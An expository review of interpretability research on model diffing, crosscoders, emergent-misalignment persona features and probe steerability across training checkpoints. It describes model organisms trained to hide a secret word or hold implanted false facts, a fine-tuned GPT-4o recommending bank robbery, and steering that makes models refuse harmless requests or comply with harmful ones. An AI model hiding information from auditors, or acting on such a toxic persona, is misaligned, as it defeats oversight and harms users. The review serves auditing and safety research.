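Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a base model and its fine-tuned version. They recorded middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each text, and at each of the five positions they averaged the difference:

δ = average of (h_ft − h_base)

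The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning. Averaging across them should mostly cancel differences that depend on a text's topic, leaving whatever shift the training added to all the texts.

The researchers read this vector with Patchscope, an existing technique. They inserted a multiple of the vector at the end of a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answered 20 everyday chat prompts, using the greatest steering strength that kept the text coherent. One Qwen model was trained only on number sequences, yet this gave it a preference for cats. Patchscope's top tokens for this model included "cat" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cat coffee.

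The full test covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false fact, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F, from synthetic documents. Six had been trained on bad advice, six had been trained to play a guessing game in which they hid a word, and one was the model with a preference for cats.

To grade readability, a language model given each training objective judged which of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to it. The average share of relevant tokens ranged from 20% to 80% across models and types of organism. These figures are somewhat generous because they use the best of the five positions. A harder test used a GPT-5 agent that was not told the objective. The agent saw the tokens and the steered answers, could send a limited number of prompts to both the base and fine-tuned models, and had to describe the purpose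 of the fine-tuning. A grader scored the description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right topic and higher scores required specifics.

| What the agent had | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The differences clearly help, but they reveal the topic far more reliably than the details. A language model wrote these descriptions, so the test doesn't quite show that a person can describe the direction. It is still better evidence than a label chosen by a researcher who already knows the answer.

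### Why narrow training leaves such a strong trace

Minder, Slocum and colleagues favour overfitting as the explanation. If every training text is about baking, the model can lower its loss by learning a bias towards baking, whatever the input.

To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's coordinate along δ, as it read a text, with the base model's coordinate on the same text. If the shift is overfitting, the edit should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text. Both happened in the Llama and Qwen models they tested. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, but those on ordinary text didn't improve.

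Differences between the model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens served as a stricter control than random vectors. Resetting the coordinate along those differences had almost no effect, except in Gemma, where any replacement from the base model was somewhat disruptive.

Adding 4,000 ordinary texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the trace, and when the two amounts were equal, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. Those two models could still learn the false facts fairly well with a much weaker trace, which suggests that the readable direction reflects the narrowness of the training more than the belief itself.

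Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. The researchers warn that narrowly trained model organisms may not represent ordinary post-training well. A high success rate on such models may therefore not carry over to ordinarily trained ones.

### One list of features for two checkpoints

An average difference is a single vector, so it mixes everything that training shifted. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits each activation into a sum of a few features, each with its own vector, from a large learned list. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) extended this idea to two models at once in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

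A crosscoder learns one list of features for both checkpoints. On a given text, feature i has a single strength f_i, but it has one vector for the base and another for the fine-tuned model. Training minimises

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,ft‖)

where ĥ is the crosscoder's reconstruction of an activation. The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction of each model. The last one penalises strong features with long vectors, which keeps the number in use small.

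To find what training changed, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two vectors. The relative decoder norm is

R_i = ‖d_i,ft‖ / (‖d_i,base‖ + ‖d_i,ft‖)

A feature with R near 0.5 is about equally strong in both models, and one with R near 1 seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base, a million features fell into three clear groups: shared, base-only and fine-tuned-only. Each model had four to five thousand features of its own, most of them hard to interpret.

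In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. They suggest this happens because the number of features is limited. A shared feature reduces error in both models, so a feature that serves only one has to explain more to be included.

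### False "new" features

Many features that appeared to be new in the fine-tuned model were already in the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this error to the crosscoder's penalty on vector length. Suppose a concept needs a vector of length 1 in each model. A shared feature has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, have a penalty of 1 each, which also totals 2. Because the penalty doesn't favour the shared feature, the crosscoder may split one concept into a "base-only" feature and a "fine-tuned-only" one. The penalty can also shrink a base vector to zero when the concept is present in the base model but weaker.

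A test for both errors finds the multiple of each supposedly new feature that best fits the base model's activations, and the multiple that best fits the fine-tuned model's. If the base model's multiple divided by the fine-tuned model's is near 0, the feature is absent from the base. In Gemma 2 2B, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, and 2,132 of them (67%) failed this test.

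Their remedy, called BatchTopK, drops the length penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, so splitting a concept across two features takes up two places instead of one. This version labelled 134 features as exclusive, one of them wrongly. To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers took the 3,176 that BatchTopK ranked as most specific to the chat model. They added either the top or the bottom half of these to the base model's activations, then ran the chat model's later layers on the result. Early in a response, the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the bottom half closed 6%.

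However, the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled no features as new in two models with narrower training, a medical version of Gemma and a Qwen model trained further on reasoning. The original crosscoder labelled 246 features as new in the Gemma model and 59 in the Qwen model, but nearly all of those labels were wrong. Perhaps neither training run created a new direction, but BatchTopK may also have missed changes too small to be included among its features.

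### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a version to catch small changes. They reserved 20% of the list for shared features and required the rest to predict the difference between the two models, by adding this term to the loss:

‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ f_i (d_i,ft − d_i,base)‖²

The sum covers only the features not reserved as shared. To make the differences easier to detect, part of the training text consisted of answers to general prompts, half generated by the base model and half by the fine-tuned model. Both models then processed all of them.

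The researchers tested ten organisms of the same four kinds as before. For each, they took the three features with the most extreme relative decoder norms, steered the fine-tuned model in both directions, steered the base model, and looked at the texts on which each feature was most active.

Steering the fine-tuned model up along the direction for the false baking fact made it mention oven temperatures in answer to unrelated questions. The base model normally denies that professional bakers recommend preheating to 450°F, but it agreed when steered up. Steering it down left its usual answer unchanged. In models trained on bad advice, steering one feature up produced more harmful answers and steering it down produced fewer, though steering down was less effective. Steering a second feature up made the models refuse harmless requests, and steering it down made them comply with harmful ones.

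The cat lover was the weakest case. Steering had inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and the steered base model's answers about favourite animals expressed affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats.

Kassem and colleagues report success on all ten organisms, compared with six for an earlier design that also reserves shared features. They count a "false positive" when a method finds nothing on an organism, but this is a miss. We can therefore infer little from their 0% rate about how often the method reports something that isn't there. To test that, they compared two identical copies of Llama and found no feature with a relative norm outside 0.492 to 0.506. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models give identical activations on the same text. Comparing Llama with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would be a harder test.

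When the researchers trained the crosscoder without the fine-tuning data, steering with the main feature for a false claim about an abortion vote in Kansas still made the fine-tuned model repeat the claim. But the model repeated it even when they steered down. This complicates the steering evidence, because steering down should have suppressed the claim.

The most extreme relative norm in that run was 52.5, presumably a percentage. If so, the feature's vector was only about 10% longer in one model than in the other, so the feature was hardly exclusive to either. Relative norm measures only length, and the cosines between the two models' vectors centred near 0.2, so much of the change may have been in direction.

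### What top-activating examples can show

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. For the model trained to hide the word "gold", the top examples for Delta-Crosscoder's feature were riddles about precious metals and wedding rings. Steering alone would not have revealed the word, because the steered model played the game and gave hints without saying it. For the cat-loving model, the top examples combined cats with number patterns like those in the model's training data.

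A feature's top examples show only its strongest activations, and they depend on which texts were searched. Kassem and colleagues normally included the fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder, so it is less surprising that features match the fine-tuning topic. However, leaving that data out gave broadly similar features. They also gave top examples and steered answers to a grader that didn't know the topic. The grader identified what the model had been fine-tuned on about as well as the activation-difference agent did, except on the cat lover.

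A similar prompt that activates a feature weakly is more informative than another that activates it strongly. Minder and colleagues found a chat feature with an activation of 57 when a user asked Gemma when it had been scared, but only 16 when the user asked when people are scared. This difference supports describing the feature as a response to questions about the model itself, whereas a list of top examples about fear could not support that description.

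### Personas behind emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of bad answers can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank.

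To find what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining text. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose average activation rose most after fine-tuning, measured on 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour. They then steered with each one and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, limiting the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

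The strongest direction ranked tenth by increase in activation. It was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a persona in chat logs. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others on the list were related to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

Steering the original GPT-4o up along the toxic persona feature produced harmful answers in the style of a comic villain. Steering the misaligned models down along it reduced their misalignment. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for satire increased factual errors.

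Among the models tested, the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest. The feature also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning, which seems sensible, but a developer would still need to know how large a rise is worrying.

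The study chose its ten features by their effect on the same prompts used to score them, which favours features that did well by chance. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, added a useful control in open models. They compared models trained on bad and good advice from the same field, so that changes due to the field would cancel out. They then took the features that shifted most, chose about 30 per model whose descriptions sounded relevant, and steered with these and with 50 random features from the same pool.

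About a fifth of the chosen features induced misalignment, while the random features almost never did. The strongest chosen feature, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misalignment in 62% of answers, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning itself. In the three other models, the average best rates were 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features and 0.06% to 0.20% for the random ones. The random features are a stronger control than random directions because they too had changed during training.

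The size of a feature's shift did not predict how well it steered, so a method that ranks directions by how much training changed them may put one unrelated to the behaviour at the top. In the OpenAI list, too, none of the nine features that rose most was among the ten that steered best. The features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it across the fine-tuned models.

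### When the direction was already there

Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters during pretraining, including unpleasant ones, and that fine-tuning on bad answers makes an unpleasant one more active because that character makes those answers more likely. The character also has other habits, so the misbehaviour spreads.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives harmful advice whenever its coordinate along some direction exceeds 5. Ordinary questions produce a coordinate of 1 before fine-tuning and 6 afterwards. Adding 5 to the original model's coordinate causes harmful advice, and subtracting 5 from the fine-tuned model's coordinate stops it. Both edits work even though the direction and the later layers' response to it are the same in both checkpoints, and fine-tuning changed only the coordinate's usual value.

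In a case like this, the checkpoint contributes a new pattern of coordinates, meaning which inputs now activate the direction and how strongly. Calling the direction itself a product of the checkpoint would be misleading, and an auditor who searched only for new directions would miss the change. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even BatchTopK crosscoders cannot distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that is active on different inputs. In their original crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of "base-only" and "chat-only" features with nearly identical vectors. In 60% of the pairs, the two features were mainly active on different texts, which suggests that some concepts had stayed the same while their use had changed.

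The evidence that the persona directions existed before fine-tuning is good but biased towards that conclusion. An autoencoder trained only on pretraining text can find only directions that this text activates, so it was unlikely to find one that fine-tuning created. Delta-Crosscoder avoids this problem because it learns from both models, and steering with its features also worked on the base. But this shows only that the base's later layers respond to such an activation, not that the base ever produces one by itself. An edit can work through a normally dormant part of the network, as the GPT-2 illusion showed.

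To find where the harmful features came from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most strongly. They found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. The texts that activate a direction can therefore differ from the texts that train a model to use it.

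Some directions do not carry over between checkpoints, such as the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B. Finding out when a direction first appears requires checkpoints from earlier in training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to track features across pretraining snapshots.

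## Pythia's training checkpoints, where readable directions rarely steer

Pretraining checkpoints can also show when a direction starts to affect a model's behaviour. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) looked for that point in Pythia, a family of open models with published intermediate checkpoints. Within the first 1% of training, probes could read the target label almost perfectly at every model size. But even at the end of training, pushing the activations along a probe's direction almost never changed the answer more than a random push did. Xun concludes that models become readable long before they become steerable. The null results look solid for the edit Xun made, but that edit was very small, and experiments with larger or better-placed edits have had more success.

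### Three measures on one grid

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained all Pythia models on the same data in the same order, according to the model card for *pythia 6.9b*, so checkpoints of different sizes are easy to compare. Each model was trained on about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. Xun used six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with checkpoints from step 1,000 (0.7% of the way through training), each doubling up to step 64,000, and the final step.

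Of the four task families, one contrasts answer formats, another adds distracting cues, a third sets the right answer against one the model already favours, and the fourth includes related but wrong material. The task families, models and checkpoints make 192 combinations. Xun reports the steering results for each of the 48 pairs of model and checkpoint.

The first measure is internal readability. For each combination, Xun trained a linear probe on activations from one layer and calculated its AUC on held-out items. The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

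The second measure ignores the probe and uses the model's output. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. The answer score for a prompt x is the logit of the designated answer t* minus the highest logit of any other token:

s(x) = z(t*) − max z(t), over all t other than t*

Xun again used AUC to measure how well this score predicts the correct label. A high AUC means the model's own output contains the answer.

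The third measure is the effect of steering. Xun scaled the probe's weights to a direction ŵ of length 1, added λŵ to the activation, and averaged the change in the answer score:

e(λ) = average of [s(x, steered) − s(x, unsteered)]

Random directions of the same length, added at the same place, gave a null distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ_null. The reported effect is

z = (e − μ) / σ_null

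and Xun treats anything between −2 and 2 as indistinguishable from random.

### Early reading and almost no steering

Probes reached an AUC of at least 0.99 at every size from step 1,000 onwards. The AUC of the models' own answers rose much more slowly. In the 12B model, it was 0.524 at step 1,000 and 0.662 at step 16,000, and reached 0.909 only at the final step. The four sizes with complete results don't show a clear trend with size, although Xun says this information arrives later in larger models. At step 32,000, the answer AUC was 0.607 for the 1B model, 0.791 for 2.8B, 0.875 for 6.9B and 0.752 for 12B.

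Steering did nothing distinguishable from random in 43 of the 48 cells. These are the z-scores:

| Step | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.59 | −0.83 | −1.81 | −2.68 | −1.88 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | −0.13 | −2.65 | −0.57 | −2.48 | −0.55 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | +0.17 | −0.07 | −0.67 | −0.00 | −0.36 | +0.63 |
| 8,000 | −0.95 | +0.25 | +1.21 | −0.91 | +0.80 | +2.49 |
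| 16,000 | +0.20 | −0.03 | +1.38 | +0.75 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | +0.55 | +1.17 | +0.13 | +0.72 | +0.70 | +1.04 |
| 64,000 | −0.16 | −0.79 | +0.12 | +0.45 | +0.51 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | −0.60 | +1.22 | +0.97 | −0.56 | +0.45 | −0.56 |

Steering towards the answer made it score significantly worse in four cells: 410M at step 2,000, 2.8B at steps 1,000 and 2,000, and 12B at step 2,000. It helped significantly in only one cell, 12B at step 8,000 (z = 2.49), and that effect was gone by step 16,000.

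If steering had no effect in any cell, we would still expect about 2.2 of 48 independent cells to pass the threshold (48 × 0.0455), because a normally distributed z-score falls outside ±2 about 4.55% of the time. Five or more would pass about 7% of the time, so the count of significant cells is weak evidence that steering has any effect. The single positive cell is no more than we would expect from noise, and Xun also treats it as possible noise.

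The evidence for early harm is stronger than the number of significant cells suggests. All 12 cells at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative, including the eight that are not significant. If the cells were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would have the same sign about once in 2,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme because the cells share prompts and the two checkpoints of each model are related, but some harm early in training is likely. From step 4,000 onwards, 21 of 36 cells are positive and one passes the significance threshold, which is what chance would produce.

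Xun's noise floor is hard to reconcile with the two significant 12B cells. It is the median absolute effect of the random pushes, and it rises with model size, from 0.004 at 160M to 0.033 at 12B. The largest effect of any probe direction at unit strength was 0.016. A typical random push in the 12B model had twice that effect, so an effect that small should not be 2.5 standard deviations from the average random push. The figures could fit together if they pool different checkpoints or strengths, or if random pushes shifted the score in a consistent direction. Until that is clear, neither cell deserves much weight.

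### What the preregistration decided

Xun fixed the measures, thresholds and decision rules before collecting the main data. This makes the null results more credible, since nobody could adjust the threshold afterwards. But the two registered hypotheses addressed other questions, and the study settled neither.

The first was that the step at which control emerges shifts with model size. The fitted slope was +0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.60 to +0.87, so the result was "indeterminate". The second was that progress through a set of milestones follows a consistent trend over training. Three sizes had a clear downward slope and three were undecided, so there was no majority. One of the three clear cases, 2.8B, counted as clear because the upper end of its interval was about six trillionths below zero. About 35% of the combinations moved backwards over training.

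Xun attributes these failures to readability, answers and steering developing at different speeds. This is a plausible interpretation of the results, but not a prediction they confirmed. The paper also reports that reading came before steering in 11 of 11 "pattern-1" units, but it defines those units as ones whose milestones occur in the expected order, so they could hardly have shown the reverse. The probes were also already near their ceiling at the first checkpoint, so no other milestone could have come before reading.

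A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model family, found the same pattern with smaller effects. Xun scores the replication as "weak", the highest verdict the registered rules allowed with fewer than three model sizes.

### A model whose checkpoints were copies

Before running any model, Xun computed a hash (a short string calculated from a file's contents) for each weight file. Identical files always have the same hash and different files almost never do, so checkpoints from different training steps should have different hashes. In the standard version of Pythia-2.8B, files labelled as different steps were identical. Xun discarded them and used another revision that passed the check.

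William Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, independently found the same problem. EleutherAI has uploaded five generations of Pythia 2.8b, and the standard versions of the latest three are corrupt. In the current standard version, the single-file weights are the same at every step and almost match the final weights of a different run, which was meant to use data with duplicates removed. The weights split across several files change from step to step, but they are copies of that other run's checkpoints.

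The first fault would ruin a study of training, because every "early" checkpoint would be a nearly finished model and a probe would seem to succeed from the start. Comparing hashes within one series catches this fault but not the second, because the files affected by the second all differ from one another. Finding the second fault requires comparing the files with those from the other run. Li reports that EleutherAI is now fixing the files.

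### The answer may be visible in the prompt

The probe's AUC of 0.99 after 0.7% of training suggests that the classes were easy to separate. At that point the 12B model's own answer score was barely better than guessing, so the probe can't have been detecting a decision that the model was about to express. A language model's activations contain information about its input long before the model can use it, so the probe may have been detecting a cue in the prompt, such as a word or format that differs between the classes.

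*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained probes on 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, using pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Average accuracy across the layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then stayed flat. But a classifier that only counted words, without using a language model, was 86% accurate.

Across four datasets, the better the word counter did, the earlier the probe succeeded:

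| What the pairs contrast | Word counter | Step at which probes reach 70% |
|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 86% | 1,000 |
| One positive or negative adjective | 80% | 2,000 |
| Mild words whose moral meaning depends on context | 63% | 5,000 |
| Correct and incorrect grammar | 59% | 6,000 |

Early readability can therefore reflect the dataset more than the model. For the third dataset, Reblitz-Richardson also ran a test that is hard to pass by spotting words, training the probe on three types of sentence and testing it on a fourth that shared almost none of their key words. The probe scored 85% on the finished model, compared with 60% for the word counter.

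Xun's study has no comparable check. Xun calls the tasks "controlled answer-format contrasts", which sounds like data in which a surface cue could reveal the label. A word counter, or a probe on the untrained model at step 0, would show how much of the 0.99 comes from the prompt.

This also weakens the paper's practical advice. Xun argues that the results strongly support using probes as monitors, but not for control. A useful monitor has to detect something the text doesn't show, though, and an AUC of 0.99 on a cue that developers can already see in the prompt is no evidence that a probe can do that.

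### The push may be too small

The other serious objection is that Xun added a vector of length 1 at every checkpoint, while the activations grew during training. The typical size of the coordinate along the probe's direction, which Xun calls headroom, rose 57-fold in the 12B model, from 0.038 to 2.16. The edit was therefore 26 times as large as the typical coordinate at step 1,000, but less than half as large by the end of training. The harm at early checkpoints may come partly from pushing the model far outside its normal range.

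Xun interprets the growth in headroom as the model representing the label more and more strongly while using it less and less. The evidence doesn't establish this, because if all activations grow, so does the coordinate along nearly any direction, even one unrelated to the label. The gap between the two classes would be a better measure. Xun also divides the effect of the unit push by the headroom and reports a ratio of at most 0.11%, but that ratio falls automatically when the headroom grows and the push stays the same.

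Reblitz-Richardson ran into a similar problem when measuring how much random noise had to be added to activations to make a probe fail. Between steps 4,000 and 36,000, this amount seemed to fall from 18.3 to 4.7. After correcting for the size of the activations, it barely changed, going from 13.8 to 15.0.

Xun has two replies. First, the dose-response curves are flat, meaning the effect stayed near zero at every strength λ tested. This would be a good answer if the strengths covered the model's normal range, but the paper doesn't list them. Second, the random directions had the same length as the probe's. This is the right control for deciding whether the probe's direction is special, but it can't show that the edit was large enough, because an edit that is too small will fail in every direction. To show that, Xun would need a positive control, such as a direction already known to change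 the answer, tested at the same length.

Still, the size of the push probably doesn't explain the result on its own. In the final 12B model, the unit push changed the answer score by about 0.0023 (0.108% of 2.16). Moving a typical coordinate to its opposite takes a push of about 4.3, which would change the score by about 0.01 if the response is linear, and the odds of the answer against its closest rival by about 1%. The estimate is noisy, but even a slope as large as the noise floor would change the score by only 0.14 and the odds by about 15%. Unless the response is strongly nonlinear, this direction has little influence at this layer.

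The same models do respond to edits along other probe directions. In Arora and colleagues' grammar experiments, such edits in Pythia-1b moved the log-odds of the next word hundreds of times more than any edit in Xun's grid. In some finished models, an edit along a probe's direction changes whether an agent asks or acts. Xun's result therefore applies to particular tasks, layers and edits, and doesn't show that probe directions in Pythia generally have no effect on behaviour.

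### Steering towards anger in CrystalCoder

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025), later published as *Linear Steerability in Language Models*, She, Li and colleagues found that steering did begin to work during the training of CrystalCoder, an open 7B model. At each checkpoint they collected activations for pairs of short scenarios, such as one that would make a person angry and one that would not. They subtracted one from the other and took the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. They then added this direction to the model's activations to try to make its replies angrier, and used ChatGPT to rate the anger.

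Steering had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, and then the ratings rose sharply. Fear also became steerable fairly early. Sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could express anger in response to a prompt before steering could produce it, so an inability to write angry text doesn't explain why steering failed earlier.

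The design also has weaknesses. The researchers report no random-direction control, and ChatGPT rated every reply against a steered answer from the finished chat model, which counted as a 10. A checkpoint whose replies read less like the finished model's might therefore score lower even if they were just as angry.

She and colleagues also steered towards correct answers on four reasoning tests. This lowered accuracy early in training and raised it later. The early drop resembles the harm in Pythia, but without a control, any large disturbance could have caused it.

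### Why the two studies differ

The most obvious difference is the amount of steering. Xun made one push of length 1 at one layer. She and colleagues used a strength of 40 at each of the top ten layers. In their examples from the finished chat model, steering towards happiness at one layer with a strength of 10 still produced a puzzled question in reply to an insult. The reply was no happier with a strength of 40 at seven layers. At eleven layers, the model gushed about being a "forever friend", and at fifteen layers with a strength of 60 it mostly repeated phrases about sharing and sunshine. An edit like Xun's would probably have had no visible effect in this model either.

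The layer may matter even more. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained a probe on Gemma-2-2B that was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering with mean differences in the early layers had no effect. The logit lens predicted steering success better. It applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation and checks whether the right token ranks first. Steering usually worked better where the right token ranked first more often. For example, steering towards "Paris" at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", but doing so at layer 13 had no effect.

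Xun used a "best site" fixed in advance. If that means the layer where the probe did best, it was a poor basis for choosing where to steer, since probes can succeed almost anywhere. But Billa's results also partly support Xun's. In fully trained Pythia models from 160M to 6.9B, steering worked for only 5 to 9 of 23 concepts, and the average gain in the target word's probability was between 1 and 4 percentage points. Billa steered with the full difference between class means, so the pushes were not limited to length 1. Pythia seems fairly hard to steer with simple methods.

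Another difference is that She and colleagues briefly fine-tuned every checkpoint on dialogue before steering it. They had a good reason, since a base checkpoint answered an insult with a notice about a new album, but fine-tuning may also make a model easier to steer. In the Olmo 3 models, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* found a readable direction in the base version, but steering along the corresponding direction had a larger effect after each later stage of training. The steering vectors were scaled in proportion to the average length of the activations, so their size doesn't explain the increase. The direction also barely changed between the three post-trained checkpoints, which suggests that the model's later layers responded to it more strongly after further training.

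Post-training doesn't always make a model easier to steer. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) could not steer the honesty of the Olmo 3 7B base model, possibly because that model doesn't follow instructions. Fine-tuned versions responded slightly, but further training on the chat branch reduced the steering score from 1.8 to 0.3, while the reasoning branch ended at 6.4.

Finally, the two studies test differently whether a concept is readable. A trained probe can find a tiny difference between two classes even when nearly all the variation in the activations comes from something else, but the first principal component finds the concept only if it accounts for much of the variation. In CrystalCoder, the anger direction looked like noise before 48% of training and matched the activations well in the upper layers after 68%, about when steering began to work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of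 Language Models* (2026) similarly found that steering works better where the two classes are further apart relative to their spread. An AUC that is already 0.99 can't measure this kind of increase in separation.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more general explanation of why a readable direction may have no effect. They represent a concept by a set of tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let r be a list with a 1 for each of those tokens and a 0 for every other token, and p the model's next-token probabilities. The total probability of the concept is r·p.

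A small push v changes the logits by about Jv, where J is the matrix of slopes from the activation to the logits. The probability of token i then changes by about

Δp_i ≈ p_i × [(Jv)_i − average of Jv]

where the average weights each token by its probability. A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and Jv, and any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

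r·Δp ≈ σ_p(Jv) × σ_p(r) × Corr_p(r, Jv)

The first factor, capacity, is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. The second, responsiveness, depends only on how likely the concept already is. The third, alignment, is whether the logits that rise belong to the concept's tokens.

Since r contains only zeros and ones, responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's total probability. It is 0.5 when P is 50% and 0.03 when P is 0.1%. If a push raises the logits of the concept's tokens by 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged, the formula gives a gain in P of 0.1 × P(1 − P). That is 2.5 percentage points when P is 50% and 0.01 points when P is 0.1%. Even a perfectly aimed push can therefore barely change P in a context where P is very low.

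Shafran and Geva tested the three factors on 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four finished models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each concept's direction was the difference of means between text about the concept and neutral text. They steered the models on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. The steering effect was 84% smaller when only capacity was low, and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low, than when all three factors were high. When alignment was low, steering towards a concept could suppress it.

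For very small pushes, these results follow from the formula, which is close to an identity. The experiment shows that the same factors still matter for pushes of a practical size, and how much those factors vary. Most of the output's sensitivity came from about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand, and those directions changed with the context. In most of the models, even the best directions for the same concept in two different contexts usually had a cosine below 0.2.

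One example uses the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". Pushing along the direction for "green" at the last token has over three times the capacity of a push at earlier tokens, but its alignment is only 0.14. A push at the word "green", seven tokens earlier, has an alignment of 0.88 and 3.2 times the effect on the final answer.

A probe is trained to separate the classes, not for any of the three factors. In these models, probe directions had only 38% more capacity than random ones, compared with 90% for differences of means. A test against random directions, like Xun's, should therefore often fail to distinguish a probe's direction from a random one.

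Under the formula, low responsiveness can't explain why steering failed in Pythia, because Xun measured logits, before the model turns them into probabilities. That leaves low capacity and poor alignment. Poor alignment could also explain the early harm, if the direction that marked the right answer raised the logits of wrong ones. Responsiveness did matter in CrystalCoder, where the test used generated text. Fine-tuning on dialogue may have made steering easier there simply by making emotional replies more likely even without steering. Measuring the three factors at each checkpoint would test both explanations.

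Shafran and Geva also used capacity to build probes that steer better, by restricting each probe to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for its concept. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score rose by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. The resulting probes often steered about as well as a plain difference of means, which doesn't require calculating capacity.

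## Which parts of a truth probe change the model's answer

Shafran and Geva's probes worked better for steering once they were confined to high-capacity directions, so an ordinary probe's direction probably mixes parts that affect the output with parts that don't. Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate these parts in a truth probe by decomposing its direction into sparse autoencoder features. They then removed groups of these features from Gemma's activations to see which groups changed Gemma's answers.

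### Splitting a probe over features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d_i is a fixed direction of length 1, and f_i is the strength of feature i on one token. There are many more features than numbers in the activation, but σ sets most of the strengths to exactly zero. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released the autoencoders that this study uses. They trained them to minimise

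‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of active features)

which trades accurate reconstruction against a short list of active features. Unlike a crosscoder, each autoencoder describes a single checkpoint.

A linear probe scores an activation by w·h. Putting the reconstruction in place of h gives

w·h ≈ w·b_dec + Σ f_i c_i, where c_i = w·d_i

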